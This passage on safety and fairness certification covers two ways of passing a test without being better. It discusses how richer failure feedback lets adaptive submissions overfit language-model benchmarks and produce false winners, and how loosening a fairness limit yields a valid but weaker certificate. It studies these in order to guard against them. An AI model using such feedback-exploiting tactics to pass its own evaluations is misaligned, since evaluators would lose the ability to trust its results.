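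When a safety test has several requirements, even a modest-looking failure message can reveal a lot. A learner can fail a test with five requirements in 31 different combinations. Over five attempts, reporting the full combination takes about 3.6 times as much data as reporting only "fail", while naming just the first failed requirement on a fixed list takes about 2.1 times as much.

Allouah and Duchi (2026) show how much damage such detail can do in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* They attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks, by submitting rules that randomly assigned each question to one of two models. In one version, they learned only when a submission set a new record for the overall score. In the other, they saw a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. In both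 versions, they then combined the promising rules by majority vote.

A false winner is a result that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 49% of trials on average with overall scores, and in 95% with task scores. On one benchmark, the rates were 0.8% and 99%. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, so they don't show how often ordinary developers are misled. But they suggest that an organiser who reports each requirement separately should not rely on the good record of single-score leaderboards.

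### Weakening the requirement until it passes

An operator can also keep the candidate and change the limit. In the student grade experiment, ordinary linear regression had an error gap of 0.27 between men and women, above the limit of 0.05. If the university raised the limit to 0.30, that model could get a certificate with enough data, even though it would be no fairer.

Counting attempts doesn't stop an operator from loosening the limit until a candidate passes. Suppose a candidate fails a limit of 0 because the upper bound on g is 0.063. The same calculation shows, with the same confidence, that g is below 0.07, so an operator who changes the limit to 0.07 gets a valid certificate without running another test. Fresh data or a smaller delta wouldn't make that certificate invalid. As with the hallway robot's deleted rule, the certificate is correct but no longer protects everyone the original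 limit protected.

Changing a requirement is sometimes the right remedy, so changes should not be banned. But deciding whether a gap of 0.30 is acceptable is a judgment about fairness, and the team that needs the certificate has an interest in the answer. Someone outside that team should approve the change after hearing from the students it affects, and the certificate should show both the original limit and the new one.
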